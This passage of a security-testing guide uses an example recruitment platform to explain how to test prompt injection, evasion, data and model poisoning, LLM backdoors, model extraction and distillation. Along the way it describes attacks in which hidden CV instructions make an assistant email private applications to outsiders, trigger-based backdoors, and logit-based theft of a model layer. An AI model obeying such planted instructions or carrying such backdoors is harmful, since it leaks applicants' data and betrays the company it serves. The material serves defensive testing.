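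| Make C return "meets" | In the CV of someone who lacks a minimum requirement | C returns "meets" |

The past applications in this test are invented, and each has a reference number that appears nowhere else. In one of OWASP's examples, the prompt requests a person's phone number, and any series of digits counts as a success. On this platform, that rule would raise a false alarm whenever B mentioned a date. Searching for one exact number avoids this.

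For the first attack, the tester checks the mail server instead of B's answer, because the answer might report an email that B didn't send or omit one that it did. OWASP considers detecting an attack where it takes effect typically more reliable than scanning the model's output.

#### Delivery

The test attack has to reach the model the way a real one would. To test indirect injection, the tester uploads the CV through the normal page on a test copy of the platform. Pasting the instruction straight into the LLM's input would skip the parser and any filters, which might remove or change the instruction.

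Retrieval adds another step. OWASP recommends first checking that the search system finds the document, and only then whether the LLM acts on it. Otherwise the tester might credit the LLM with resisting an instruction that it never received. The tester should also put instructions in documents that match a question poorly, because search systems sometimes return these too. (An attacker can also poison retrieval data with false facts, which need no instruction.)

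The email restrictions need a test without the LLM, in which the tester sends forbidden requests, such as one to email an outside address, directly to the software that controls email. If the software accepts them, the restrictions exist only in B's written instructions, and a successful injection could override them.

#### Variation and repetition

The tester then rewrites each attack in different ways to get past any filters. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter describes a newer style of attack that uses long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

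According to OWASP, the number of variations an attack needs has only a limited effect on the risk. Needing many variations may rule out casual experimenters, but tools for generating them are widely available, so a system has to withstand more determined attackers if the harm would be severe.

The tester runs each attack several times with the same model version, instructions, tools and permissions as in production. For B, the test should also include multi-turn conversations. A model that refuses an instruction at first may comply after the attacker gradually changes the subject, and OWASP warns that resistance in a single turn does not predict resistance over a session.

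#### Judging severity

Under OWASP's procedure, the company decides whether a successful attack counts as a failure by weighing the severity of the harm against the likelihood that an attacker will deliver the input. For indirect injection, that likelihood depends on whether the attacker can get the content into the system unnoticed. This is easy on the recruitment platform, because anyone can upload a CV.

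Suppose an instruction in a CV makes B email a past application to an outsider in one run out of 50. The company should probably fail the system. OWASP warns against dismissing severe outcomes because they are rare, and a candidate can repeat the attack by applying again. An alert might make some attacks acceptable if staff can respond before harm occurs, but they cannot recall an email once it reaches another company's server.

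As in the evasion test, the tester also has to check honest CVs. A filter might reject an applicant for a security job who describes experience with prompt injection, or one of the many cover letters that ask the reader to do something, such as contact a referee.

The company repeats the whole test before each deployment and at regular intervals, adding new attacks as they appear.

### How well current models resist injection

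AI developers publish some of their own test results in system cards, reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes prompt injection in its tests of agents. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on an indirect injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Gray Swan released results for newer models in December. The December figures below come from iAfrica and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

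| Model | Developer | Published | Attempts | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 15 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | July 2026 | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | December 2026 | 15 | 2.3% |
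| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | December 2026 | 15 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | December 2026 | 15 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | December 2026 | 15 | 94.3% |

The July and December results may not be directly comparable, because the tracker now refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark. Within each month, however, the differences between LLMs are large. The recruitment company's choice of LLM could change its risk by a factor of ten or more, so it should ask suppliers for these figures before signing a contract.

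Gray Swan (2026) states that it funds its public evaluations itself and fully controls the findings. It also does private evaluations for AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. These are possible conflicts of interest, though the poor performance of Nvidia's own model is somewhat reassuring.

A model's resistance to prompt injection also varies with its task. According to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

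The later Opus 4.8 resisted attacks in coding less well than this. According to VentureBeat, an attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The attacks may have been harder to resist, so the model was not necessarily weaker. For this reason, the company should ask for the details of a test as well as its headline result.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that injection attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. This result is remarkable, but it does not refute David C's doubt that anyone can rule out injection completely. OpenAI expressed a similar doubt in December 2025, according to The Decoder. The scenarios also involved Anthropic's own browser software, whereas B would use whatever safeguards the recruitment company set up.

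*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Participants had to hijack the agent and also hide this from its user. The analysis, which involved researchers from AI laboratories and the US and UK governments, found that every model failed at least once. The recruitment company should therefore not count on recruiters to notice an attack.

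Direct injection now seems easier to resist than indirect injection. Cross reports that in October 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% robust against indirect ones. If these are the shares of attacks that failed, about one direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with one indirect attack in 35. On the recruitment platform, indirect injection is also open to more attackers, since far more people can upload a CV than can log in as a recruiter.

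None of these tests used a system that reads CVs and sends email from a company account. Their results can help the company choose an LLM, but the company still has to test B and C as it has configured them.

### Whether prompt injection is a kind of evasion

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) includes prompt injection in its guide *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* gives prompt injection and data manipulation as examples of the methods the guide covers. The OWASP AI Exchange separates evasion ("Bypassing decisions") from prompt injection ("Manipulating behaviour of GenAI systems"), and NIST's taxonomy also numbers them separately.

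It makes sense to group prompt injection with adversarial examples because both use a crafted input to make a trained model behave wrongly, and attackers can use the same methods to find that input. One jailbreaking method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses an LLM's parameters to calculate which extra characters will make a refusal less likely. This closely resembles the gradient search for adversarial examples, and the results also transfer to models whose parameters are secret. However, *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* notes that attackers rarely use such methods in practice because the resulting text is cryptic.

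Some attacks on component C are also hard to classify. For example, a CV might include a false note stating that a recruiter has already checked the candidate's qualifications. The note contains no instruction, so it is evasion by the definitions used here. But it might work for the same reason as an instruction, if C treats it as a message from the company.

The best argument for distinguishing the two is that they have different causes. If C were an LLM with a perfectly enforced boundary between instructions and data, instructions in a CV could no longer control its answer, so prompt injection would disappear. A candidate could still mislead C by describing a short internship as "extensive experience", because C has to read the CV to judge it.

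The possible harm also differs. Evasion or an injection can at most make C choose the wrong one of its two labels, but an injection in B can start an action that no recruiter asked for.

#### Testing both on component C

The choice matters most when the company reports and acts on the test results. Suppose the tester takes 50 CVs that every human reviewer rejects and makes two versions of each, one with misleading wording and one with an added instruction. C returns "meets" for none of the originals, eight of the reworded CVs and four of the CVs with an added instruction.

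If the plan has a single entry for evasion that also counts prompt injections, the result is 12 successes in 100 attacks. The company might then add a filter that removes instructions. If the filter worked perfectly, the success rate would fall to 8%, which would look like a partial solution to one problem. With two separate entries, the company would see that the filter had stopped all the injections and none of the evasion.

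The two sets of CVs also need different checks. An added instruction does not change the candidate's qualifications, so "does not meet" is still the correct answer. Rewording can accidentally add a qualification, so someone has to check the reworded CVs for this.

Most of the remaining work is the same for both tests, because the tester can use the same original CVs, upload page, measure of success and number of repetitions. A third version of each CV, with both changes, would show whether misleading wording makes an instruction more effective or helps it get past the filter.

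Evasion and prompt injection also share several controls. For input threats in general, including these two, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends limiting queries, monitoring use and detecting unusual inputs. The BSI's broad category therefore makes sense in a guide to countermeasures. It also comes with a useful way to describe attacks. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) distinguishes them by goal, mechanism, type of disguise, entry point, targeted component and the attacker's position. The recruitment company could record these details for every test while keeping "evasion" and "prompt injection" as separate entries. It could then find borderline cases, such as the false note, by their mechanism even if two testers had labelled them differently.

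### Component A and its text parser

Component A takes only 40 numbers as input, so it never receives instructions. An instruction in a CV to give a high score can affect A only through the features that the parser extracts from it.

The text can still change A's score through the parser. The applicant in the evasion test had a total of −0.40, and each advertised skill named in the CV added 0.15. If a hidden instruction to B named the one missing skill, the parser would count it, raising the total to −0.25 and the estimated probability of success from 0.40 to 0.44. This would be evasion of A, even if the applicant meant only to inject instructions into B.

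The company can check for this in a single run of the injection test, with almost no extra work. Every CV in the test passes through the same parser, so the tester can record A's score before and after adding the instruction. Any difference means the parser has turned part of the hidden text into a feature.

The parser also writes text from strangers to a database, which makes ordinary SQL injection possible if its developers did not use parameterised queries. A penetration tester should check this.

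Prompt injection could affect A if the company replaced the parser with an LLM that read each CV and filled in the 40 features. A candidate could then instruct the parser to record ten extra years of experience. A would correctly calculate a score from the false number, and at 0.20 per year the total would rise by 2. The company would have to add the new parser to its list of components and test it for prompt injection.

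## Poisoning: changing what a model learns or reads

A poisoning attack changes the model or the data it depends on, and the harm may appear weeks later, when an innocent person uses the system. Evasion and prompt injection instead take effect through the input the model is processing. On the recruitment platform, a single application can influence both A, which learns from past applications, and B, which looks them up.

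### How poisoning works in a small classifier

Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning by its effect. Availability poisoning makes the model worse on inputs in general. Targeted poisoning affects a few chosen inputs, and a backdoor takes effect only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* has only two categories. It calls availability poisoning "sabotage" and treats "backdoor" as another name for targeted poisoning.

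A logistic regression such as component A is simple enough to show each mechanism. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded outcomes as likely as possible. With the best weights, every feature j satisfies

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0

The sum runs over all training records, yᵢ is 1 if candidate i succeeded at interview and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the model's score for that candidate. For a yes/no feature, xᵢⱼ is 1 for candidates who have it and 0 for the rest. The average score of the candidates with the feature therefore equals the share of them who succeeded, so an attacker who changes that share in the training data changes the scores.

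A simple example is a classifier with one feature, relevant experience, and 1,000 training records. Of the 500 candidates with experience, 80% succeeded, compared with 20% of the 500 without, so the model learns scores of 0.8 and 0.2. If an attacker flips the outcomes of a random share r of the records, the scores become 0.8 − 0.6r and 0.2 + 0.6r. With 30% of the outcomes flipped, the scores are 0.62 and 0.38, and the model still ranks candidates in the right order. The scores become equal only when 50% are flipped. An attacker who could see all the data could make them equal with 300 flips instead of 500, by changing 150 successes in the first group and 150 failures in the second.

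Now suppose the attacker wants to help only the graduates of one college. The training data contains 20 of them, and four succeeded, so their average score is 0.2. Adding m false successes raises it to (4 + m)/(20 + m), which passes 0.5 when m reaches 13. If the college had 200 past applicants with the same success rate, the attacker would need 121 false records.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker chooses a feature that no honest candidate has, such as a certificate that nobody has awarded for years, so that every training record with it comes from the attacker. If these records all have good outcomes, training gives the certificate a large positive weight, however many honest records there are. Most training software penalises large weights, so one or two false records may not be enough. Once the company has retrained the model, the attacker can add the certificate to any weak CV.

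#### Poisoning without control of the labels

These examples assume that the attacker can falsify outcomes, but a candidate on the platform cannot write their own interview result. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker controls the training examples but not their labels. These attacks usually need more examples than attacks that falsify labels, but they are more realistic.

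A recruitment agency could try this on A by adding the old certificate to the CVs of candidates who are better than they look on paper. Suppose 30 such candidates would each score 0.5 without the certificate, and 24 of them succeed at interview. To raise their average score to 0.8, training has to give the certificate a weight of about 1.39, if the other weights barely change. The agency could then add the certificate to the CV of the weak applicant from the evasion test, which would raise the logit from −0.40 to 0.99 and p from 0.40 to about 0.73.

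The agency gains nothing if the 30 candidates do only as well as their CVs predict, because the other features already explain their success. It needs information about them that A lacks. That is a real obstacle, but a recruitment agency's job is to judge people on more than their CVs.

#### Changing the model directly

Data poisoning works through training, while model poisoning changes the model directly. Someone with write access to A's parameters could raise the certificate's weight from 0 to 5 without changing any records. The weak applicant's logit would then be 4.60, and p would be about 0.99.

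Inspecting the training data would reveal nothing wrong. But the company could retrain A on the same data with the same settings and compare the 41 parameters with those in use. Any difference beyond rounding would need an explanation. This check would not detect poisoned data, because the retrained model would learn the same false pattern.

### Where an attacker can get in

Predictive models are most exposed to poisoning when they learn from data collected during their own operation. The OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of someone who posts positive reviews from fake accounts so that a system recommends a product more often. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar weakness in detectors that protect industrial equipment. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings, so an attacker who imitates faulty sensors while those readings are collected may teach the detectors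 to ignore a later attack.

The taxonomy describes poisoning as difficult in practice, but it lists three known cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. Attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious messages would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to make the service misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from new data after release. Component A does too, but the company has up to three months to check a record before A learns from it.

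Attackers have other ways to poison generative models. Some training datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content. Developers often collect fine-tuning data from outside contractors, some of whom could be malicious. A ready-made model that a company downloads may already contain a backdoor, and researchers have found that some backdoors survive later fine-tuning or safety training.

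| Entry point | What it can change | Access an attacker needs | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview outcomes | A | An employee's login | The company |
| Applications used in retraining | A | A candidate's upload, followed by an interview | The company |
| Pre-training text | The LLM behind B and C | A web page that the supplier collects | The supplier |
| Fine-tuning data | The LLM behind B and C | A role in producing the supplier's data | The supplier |
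| The LLM's parameters | B and C | Access to the supplier's systems or its own suppliers | The supplier |
| The document store | B's answers | A candidate's upload | The company |

If the company fine-tuned the LLM or ran a downloaded copy, it would have to take over some of the supplier's tests.

### Whether altered retrieval data counts as poisoning

Changing B's document store leaves the LLM's parameters the same, so published guides disagree about whether it is poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack during training and place "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection. The OWASP AI Exchange uses a wider definition of data poisoning that includes data added to a model's input. Ward and Harguess (2025) also use the wider definition in *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, and name data poisoning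 as one of the main attacks on such systems. The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* treats a break-in to the database that holds this input data as a conventional attack with consequences specific to AI.

The practical argument for the wider definition is that companies use both retrieved documents and training data to control what a model does. The OWASP AI Exchange therefore applies the same security controls to both. The attacks are also similar, since the attacker plants something in advance and waits for another person to trigger it.

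But altered retrieval data can take effect at the next question, and removing the altered document should end the attack. An attacker may also need very little altered data. Vassilev and colleagues cite a method, Phantom, that achieved several kinds of attack with one planted document. Inspecting or retraining the LLM would not reveal the attack, because the LLM has not changed.

For the recruitment company, the choice of category could determine whether anyone runs the test. If the plan lists the document store under training-data poisoning, the team may leave the test to the supplier, which trains the LLM but has no control over the store and cannot test it. If the plan lists the store under prompt injection, a tester may plant only instructions and no false facts. Altered retrieval data should therefore have its own entry in the test plan, assigned to the company. Here, "data poisoning"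 is used in its narrower sense.

### How many poisoned documents an LLM needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the amount of poisoned data needed to attack an LLM grows with the size of its training dataset. Researchers had mainly expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large models are hard to poison, because even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

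The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

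Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They compared the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack.

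The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, although putting many in each batch made them less effective. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack.

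#### What the result leaves open

The study's largest model had 13 billion parameters, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, so the study does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial chatbot. A backdoor that made B email a document to an outsider might take many more examples.

Commercial models go through further training after learning from web text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic further training, and they describe earlier evidence on persistence as inconclusive. In their language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had introduced it.

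They conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because larger datasets give attackers more places to plant roughly the same number of documents. This seems right for getting a backdoor into the training data, but it is less certain for the finished product, since the supplier may filter out the documents or train the behaviour away.

#### Counts and percentages

Results can differ for predictive models. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker who flips labels may need to change a large percentage of the data to ruin a model's general performance. An attack on one group within the data needs false records in proportion to the group's size. By contrast, one intrusion-detection defence they cite assumes that attackers poison less than 2% of the data, but this is not a measured limit.

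The two sets of results mostly concern different goals, so they do not show that percentages matter for predictive models and counts for LLMs. In the small classifier, ruining the model took a fixed share of all the records, and helping the graduates of one college took a fixed share of that group's records. The backdoor had no honest records to outweigh, so the size of the dataset hardly mattered. Something similar may explain the LLM result, because honest documents almost never contain the trigger, but the study does not establish this.

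A tester should therefore report both the number and the share of poisoned records, because the share alone can make an attack look harder than it is. For example, 1% of 2,000 applications is 20 CVs, which a recruitment agency could submit in an afternoon.

### What a poisoning test can show

#### Provenance and access

The company can begin by listing everyone who can add or change a record, then trying to do so from accounts that should not have permission. It can also check whether each record shows its source, the time of each change and the person responsible. These checks find gaps in access control and record-keeping, but they do not show whether a record is true, because a dishonest candidate can submit false information through the same upload page as everyone else.

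For a downloaded model, the company can compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but not that the developer's training data was clean. The OWASP AI Exchange adds that a complete check has to include supporting files, such as the configuration and tokenizer, because changing one of these can also alter the model's behaviour.

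#### Validation on held-out data

Availability poisoning usually shows up as a fall in accuracy on data that the company has kept out of training. A backdoor may not. If t is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, the measured accuracy is

(1 − t) × accuracy on ordinary inputs + t × accuracy on inputs with the trigger

If the test set contains no triggers, t is zero and the second part disappears. Even if one CV in 200 contained the trigger and the model got every one of those wrong, the result would fall by only half a percentage point. The company would probably put that down to chance.

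Validation can also fail if the test data comes from the same source as the training data. Suppose an insider adds 30 applications with false outcomes, and the company sets aside a fifth of its records for validation. About six of the false ones will end up in the test set. The poisoned model's predictions will match those false outcomes, and its accuracy may even appear to improve. The company should keep a separate set of older applications whose outcomes someone has checked by hand, and prevent the people who enter new outcomes from editing that set.

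#### Harmless markers

A tester can plant an invented record with a unique reference and follow it through the real pipeline. If the record reaches the training table, an attacker's record could too. If a duplicate check or a human reviewer stops it, the tester knows which control worked. The test is fairly safe because the record does not need to change the model's behaviour, but the tester should still use a copy of the platform or remove the record before the next retraining.

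This shows only that the route is open, not how much damage poisoned data could do.

#### Searching for triggers

Some tools analyze a trained model to calculate which pattern would most reliably make it misclassify inputs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that these tools generally assume a fixed trigger, such as a small patch in one corner of an image. The tools may miss a trigger that depends on meaning or changes with the input.

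The OWASP AI Exchange warns that people cannot find backdoors by reading a model's parameters, because they cannot interpret the numbers. This is true of an LLM, but A has only 41 parameters, and each weight belongs to a named feature. A reviewer can sort the weights by size, compare them with last quarter's and ask why the weight for an obsolete certificate has suddenly risen. The cause might be innocent, and research cited in the taxonomy found that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern in the data without further assumptions about the attack. The reviewer would therefore have to look at the applications that raised the weight, starting with who submitted them.

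The company can try suspicious phrases on B and C, but there are too many possible triggers to test them all, so a clean result would be only weak evidence that neither has a backdoor. Methods that examine an LLM's internal calculations need its parameters, which the company doesn't have, so it can only ask whether the supplier uses such methods. The limits on B's email permissions would help against a backdoor as well as an injection.

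#### Comparing retrieval before and after an edit

For B, the tester can ask a fixed set of questions and record which documents the search system returns and what B answers. The tester then adds or edits a document and asks the same questions again. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends making this change with the access a real attacker would have. It also suggests forging details such as the author or date to see whether the system trusts the document more than it should.

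The tester should ask each question several times both before and after the edit, or an ordinary change in the wording of the answers could look like a successful attack.

### One application in two components

Suppose the tester uploads an invented applicant's CV to a test copy of the platform. The CV names the obsolete certificate, which in this copy is one of A's 40 features. It also contains the false sentence "Since March, the company has accepted provisional driving licences." This sentence gives B no instruction, so any effect it has is not prompt injection.

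The tester follows the CV through the upload page, the parser and the application database. This part of the test covers both components, as do the checks on who can edit the record and whether its source is visible. The application moves immediately from the database to B's document store, but it reaches A's training data only after an interview, so the tester also enters an invented outcome.

For A, the tester retrains the model with and without the record and compares the weights, the rankings and the accuracy on the hand-checked applications. A single record in a training set of 2,000 will probably change very little, so the tester then repeats the experiment with 10, 30 and 100 invented applicants, once with false outcomes to represent a dishonest employee, and once with outcomes that a real interviewer might have given to represent a recruitment agency. After each retraining, the tester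 adds the certificate to some weak CVs and counts how many rise above the cut-off, because the original validation set would not show this.

For B, one record may be enough. The tester asks 20 questions about company policy, five times each, before and after the upload. Suppose the search system returned no applications before the upload, but afterwards returns the invented one for three questions, and B repeats the false rule in four of the 15 answers to those questions. The search is partly at fault, because it should never treat an applicant's CV as a source of company policy. The company could limit the search to the policy folder for policy questions and run the test again.

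| Step | Run once or separately? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the record and trace its marker to the database | Once | A and B share the upload page, parser and database |
| Check access rights and the record's source | Once for the database | The training table and document store need their own access checks |
| Measure the effect on the model's output | Separately | A needs retraining, while B needs repeated questions |
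| Search for a trigger | Separately | The company can read A's weights but not the LLM's parameters |
| Delete the record and check that its effect has gone | Separately | B depends on the search index and any cached copies, while A keeps what it learned until the next retraining |

OWASP recommends checking that a deleted document also disappears from the search index and from any cache. On the recruitment platform, deleting a poisoned record from B's store could falsely reassure the company, because A would keep using the poisoned weights for up to three months. If the company discovers a poisoned record mid-quarter, it should retrain A without that record or return to an earlier version that it knows to be clean.

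## Model extraction and data leakage

Poisoning puts something into a model or its data, but an attacker can also take something out. On the recruitment platform, an attacker might want:

- the model itself, such as the 41 parameters of component A
- the training data, such as the past applications from which A learned
- the fact that a certain person is in the training data
- the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to B or C
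- retrieval data, such as the past applications in B's document store
- other users' inputs, such as the questions that another recruiter typed into B

One test cannot cover all of these, because one attack can succeed without the others. For example, an attacker could copy A perfectly without learning any applicant's name, and a recruiter could get B to show a restricted application without learning anything about the LLM's parameters.

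### Extracting component A

An attacker can copy a logistic regression from its scores alone, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed. Anyone who sees A's score p can work back to the total z:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Since z is the constant b plus the weighted features, each CV with known features and a known score gives the attacker one linear equation. The unknowns are b and the 40 weights, so 41 equations are enough if none follows from the others. For example, if every test CV listed exactly three projects, the attacker could not separate the weight for projects from b.

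The simplest extraction method is to upload one CV and then change one feature at a time. The weak applicant from the evasion test has a logit of −0.40, so p is 0.4013. One more year of relevant experience raises p to 0.4502. Converting both scores back to logits gives −0.40 and −0.20, so the weight for a year of experience is 0.20. Changing 40 features this way takes 41 queries, including the one for the original CV.

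Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions trained on several datasets by querying them, and each copy gave the same label as the original on every input they tested. They also copied models they had trained on Amazon's machine-learning service, including one with ten classes that took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the number of training records, so a model built from years of data can take as few queries to copy as one built from very little.

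Copying A would be harder for a recruiter, who uploads CVs and cannot enter the 40 numbers directly. The recruiter would need to know which features the parser extracts. Tramèr and colleagues solved a similar problem with Amazon's service, which sorted numbers into ranges before scoring them. They varied one number until the output jumped, which revealed where each range ended. The attacker also needs to know what type of model to solve for, as *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, points out. But an unsure attacker can try several types and keep the one that best predicts new scores.

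Query limits offer only a little protection, because 41 uploads in a week would be normal for a busy recruiter. The quarterly retraining helps more, since it makes any copy out of date.

#### Rounded scores and ranks

The company could show recruiters less precise scores. The table repeats the calculation for a year of experience, whose true weight is 0.20.

| Scores that recruiters see | Original CV | One more year | Estimated weight |
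|---|---|---|---|
| Four decimal places | 0.4013 | 0.4502 | 0.20 |
| Two decimal places | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.205 |
| One decimal place | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Rounding the score to one decimal place makes the estimated weight twice as large as it should be, but the attacker can reduce the error by changing the input by more. Adding ten years would raise the displayed score to 0.8, and dividing the change in the logit by ten gives a weight of 0.18.

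In experiments on a related type of model with more than two classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on extraction. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack that used only labels.

An attacker can copy the model even from labels alone. If recruiters saw only whether a candidate was above the cut-off, the attacker could search for CVs at the cut-off, where z is 0. For two-class linear models, this took about 50 times as many queries as solving equations. Another method needed 827 queries on average to produce a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

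The 2016 experiments did not cover ranks, but algebra shows what an attacker could learn from them. Suppose a CV with three extra skills ranks above the same CV with two extra years of experience, while four extra years rank above five extra skills. A skill must then be worth between 0.67 and 0.8 of a year. The true figure is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. More comparisons would narrow the range. Ranks cannot reveal b or the overall size of the weights, because changing b or doubling every weight leaves the order the same. But a dishonest candidate needs only the ratios to work out which edits to a CV help most.

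The company should therefore test extraction with exactly the output that recruiters see. The tester builds a copy of A, gives both the same pairs of new CVs, and counts how often they rank a pair in the same order.

### Recovering part of an LLM

An LLM ends with a calculation much like component A's. The rest of the model turns the prompt into a list of hidden numbers, g. The final layer multiplies these by a table of weights, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a logit:

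logits = W · g

With A, the attacker knows the features that go into the multiplication, but nobody outside the supplier sees g, so the same method cannot recover W exactly.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovers much of a model's final layer. This layer uses a matrix, W, to turn a list of hidden numbers, g, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The attack depends on g being much shorter than the list of logits. In one version of LLaMA, g has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so every list of 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 patterns. An attacker can send many random prompts and count how many of the resulting lists are linearly independent. The count stops rising at 4,096, which reveals the length of g. The same lists also reveal W, except for an unknown linear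 transformation of g.

Commercial services did not return the logits for every token. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let customers raise the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used this setting to push four new tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a fixed reference token, until they had covered the vocabulary.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The attack also revealed the length of the hidden vector that GPT-3.5 Turbo feeds into its final layer, and the paper estimates that recovering that whole layer would cost under $2,000 in queries. OpenAI had given permission for the attack, and both OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to prevent it or make it more expensive.

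The attack recovers one layer. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend it, because the calculations in the earlier layers are not linear. They also see no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Their result shows that a commercial LLM's parameters are not completely hidden, but an attacker gets far less than the working copy of A that 41 queries produce.

### Imitating an LLM from its outputs

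An attacker can get a working model without the LLM's parameters by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and AI developers commonly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The copy has different parameters from the original and only approximates its behaviour.

Developers reported several large extraction campaigns in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Tangermann, in *Anthropic Furious at DeepSeek for Copying Its AI Without Permission*, adds that Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, which allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. He also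 writes that Google complained of attempts to clone Gemini with up to 100,000 queries. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter to a US congressional committee in which OpenAI claims that Chinese companies have moved beyond collecting a model's written reasoning. OpenAI says they use multi-stage processes that also involve generating synthetic data, cleaning it on a large scale and training on preferences between answers.

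These figures come from the companies that say they are victims, which have a commercial interest and face accusations of taking other people's data themselves. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how good the resulting copies are. The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which cites early evidence that new methods reduced the harvested data by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. Cutting the data by 90% may reduce what an attacker learns by less than 90%.

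### What a customer of a hosted LLM has to test

The recruitment company could not fix a weakness that a tester found in the supplier's interface, and an extraction test might break the supplier's terms of service. The company can reasonably leave this test to the supplier, unless it has paid to fine-tune its own version of the LLM.

The company has to do its own testing for leaks of its prompts and documents, because the LLM may be working as its supplier intended even when B reveals a restricted application.

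### Membership inference

An employer with access to A's scores could use membership inference to find out which of its staff have applied for jobs elsewhere. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that the risk is higher if a model overfits, meaning it has stored details of individual training records as well as general patterns.

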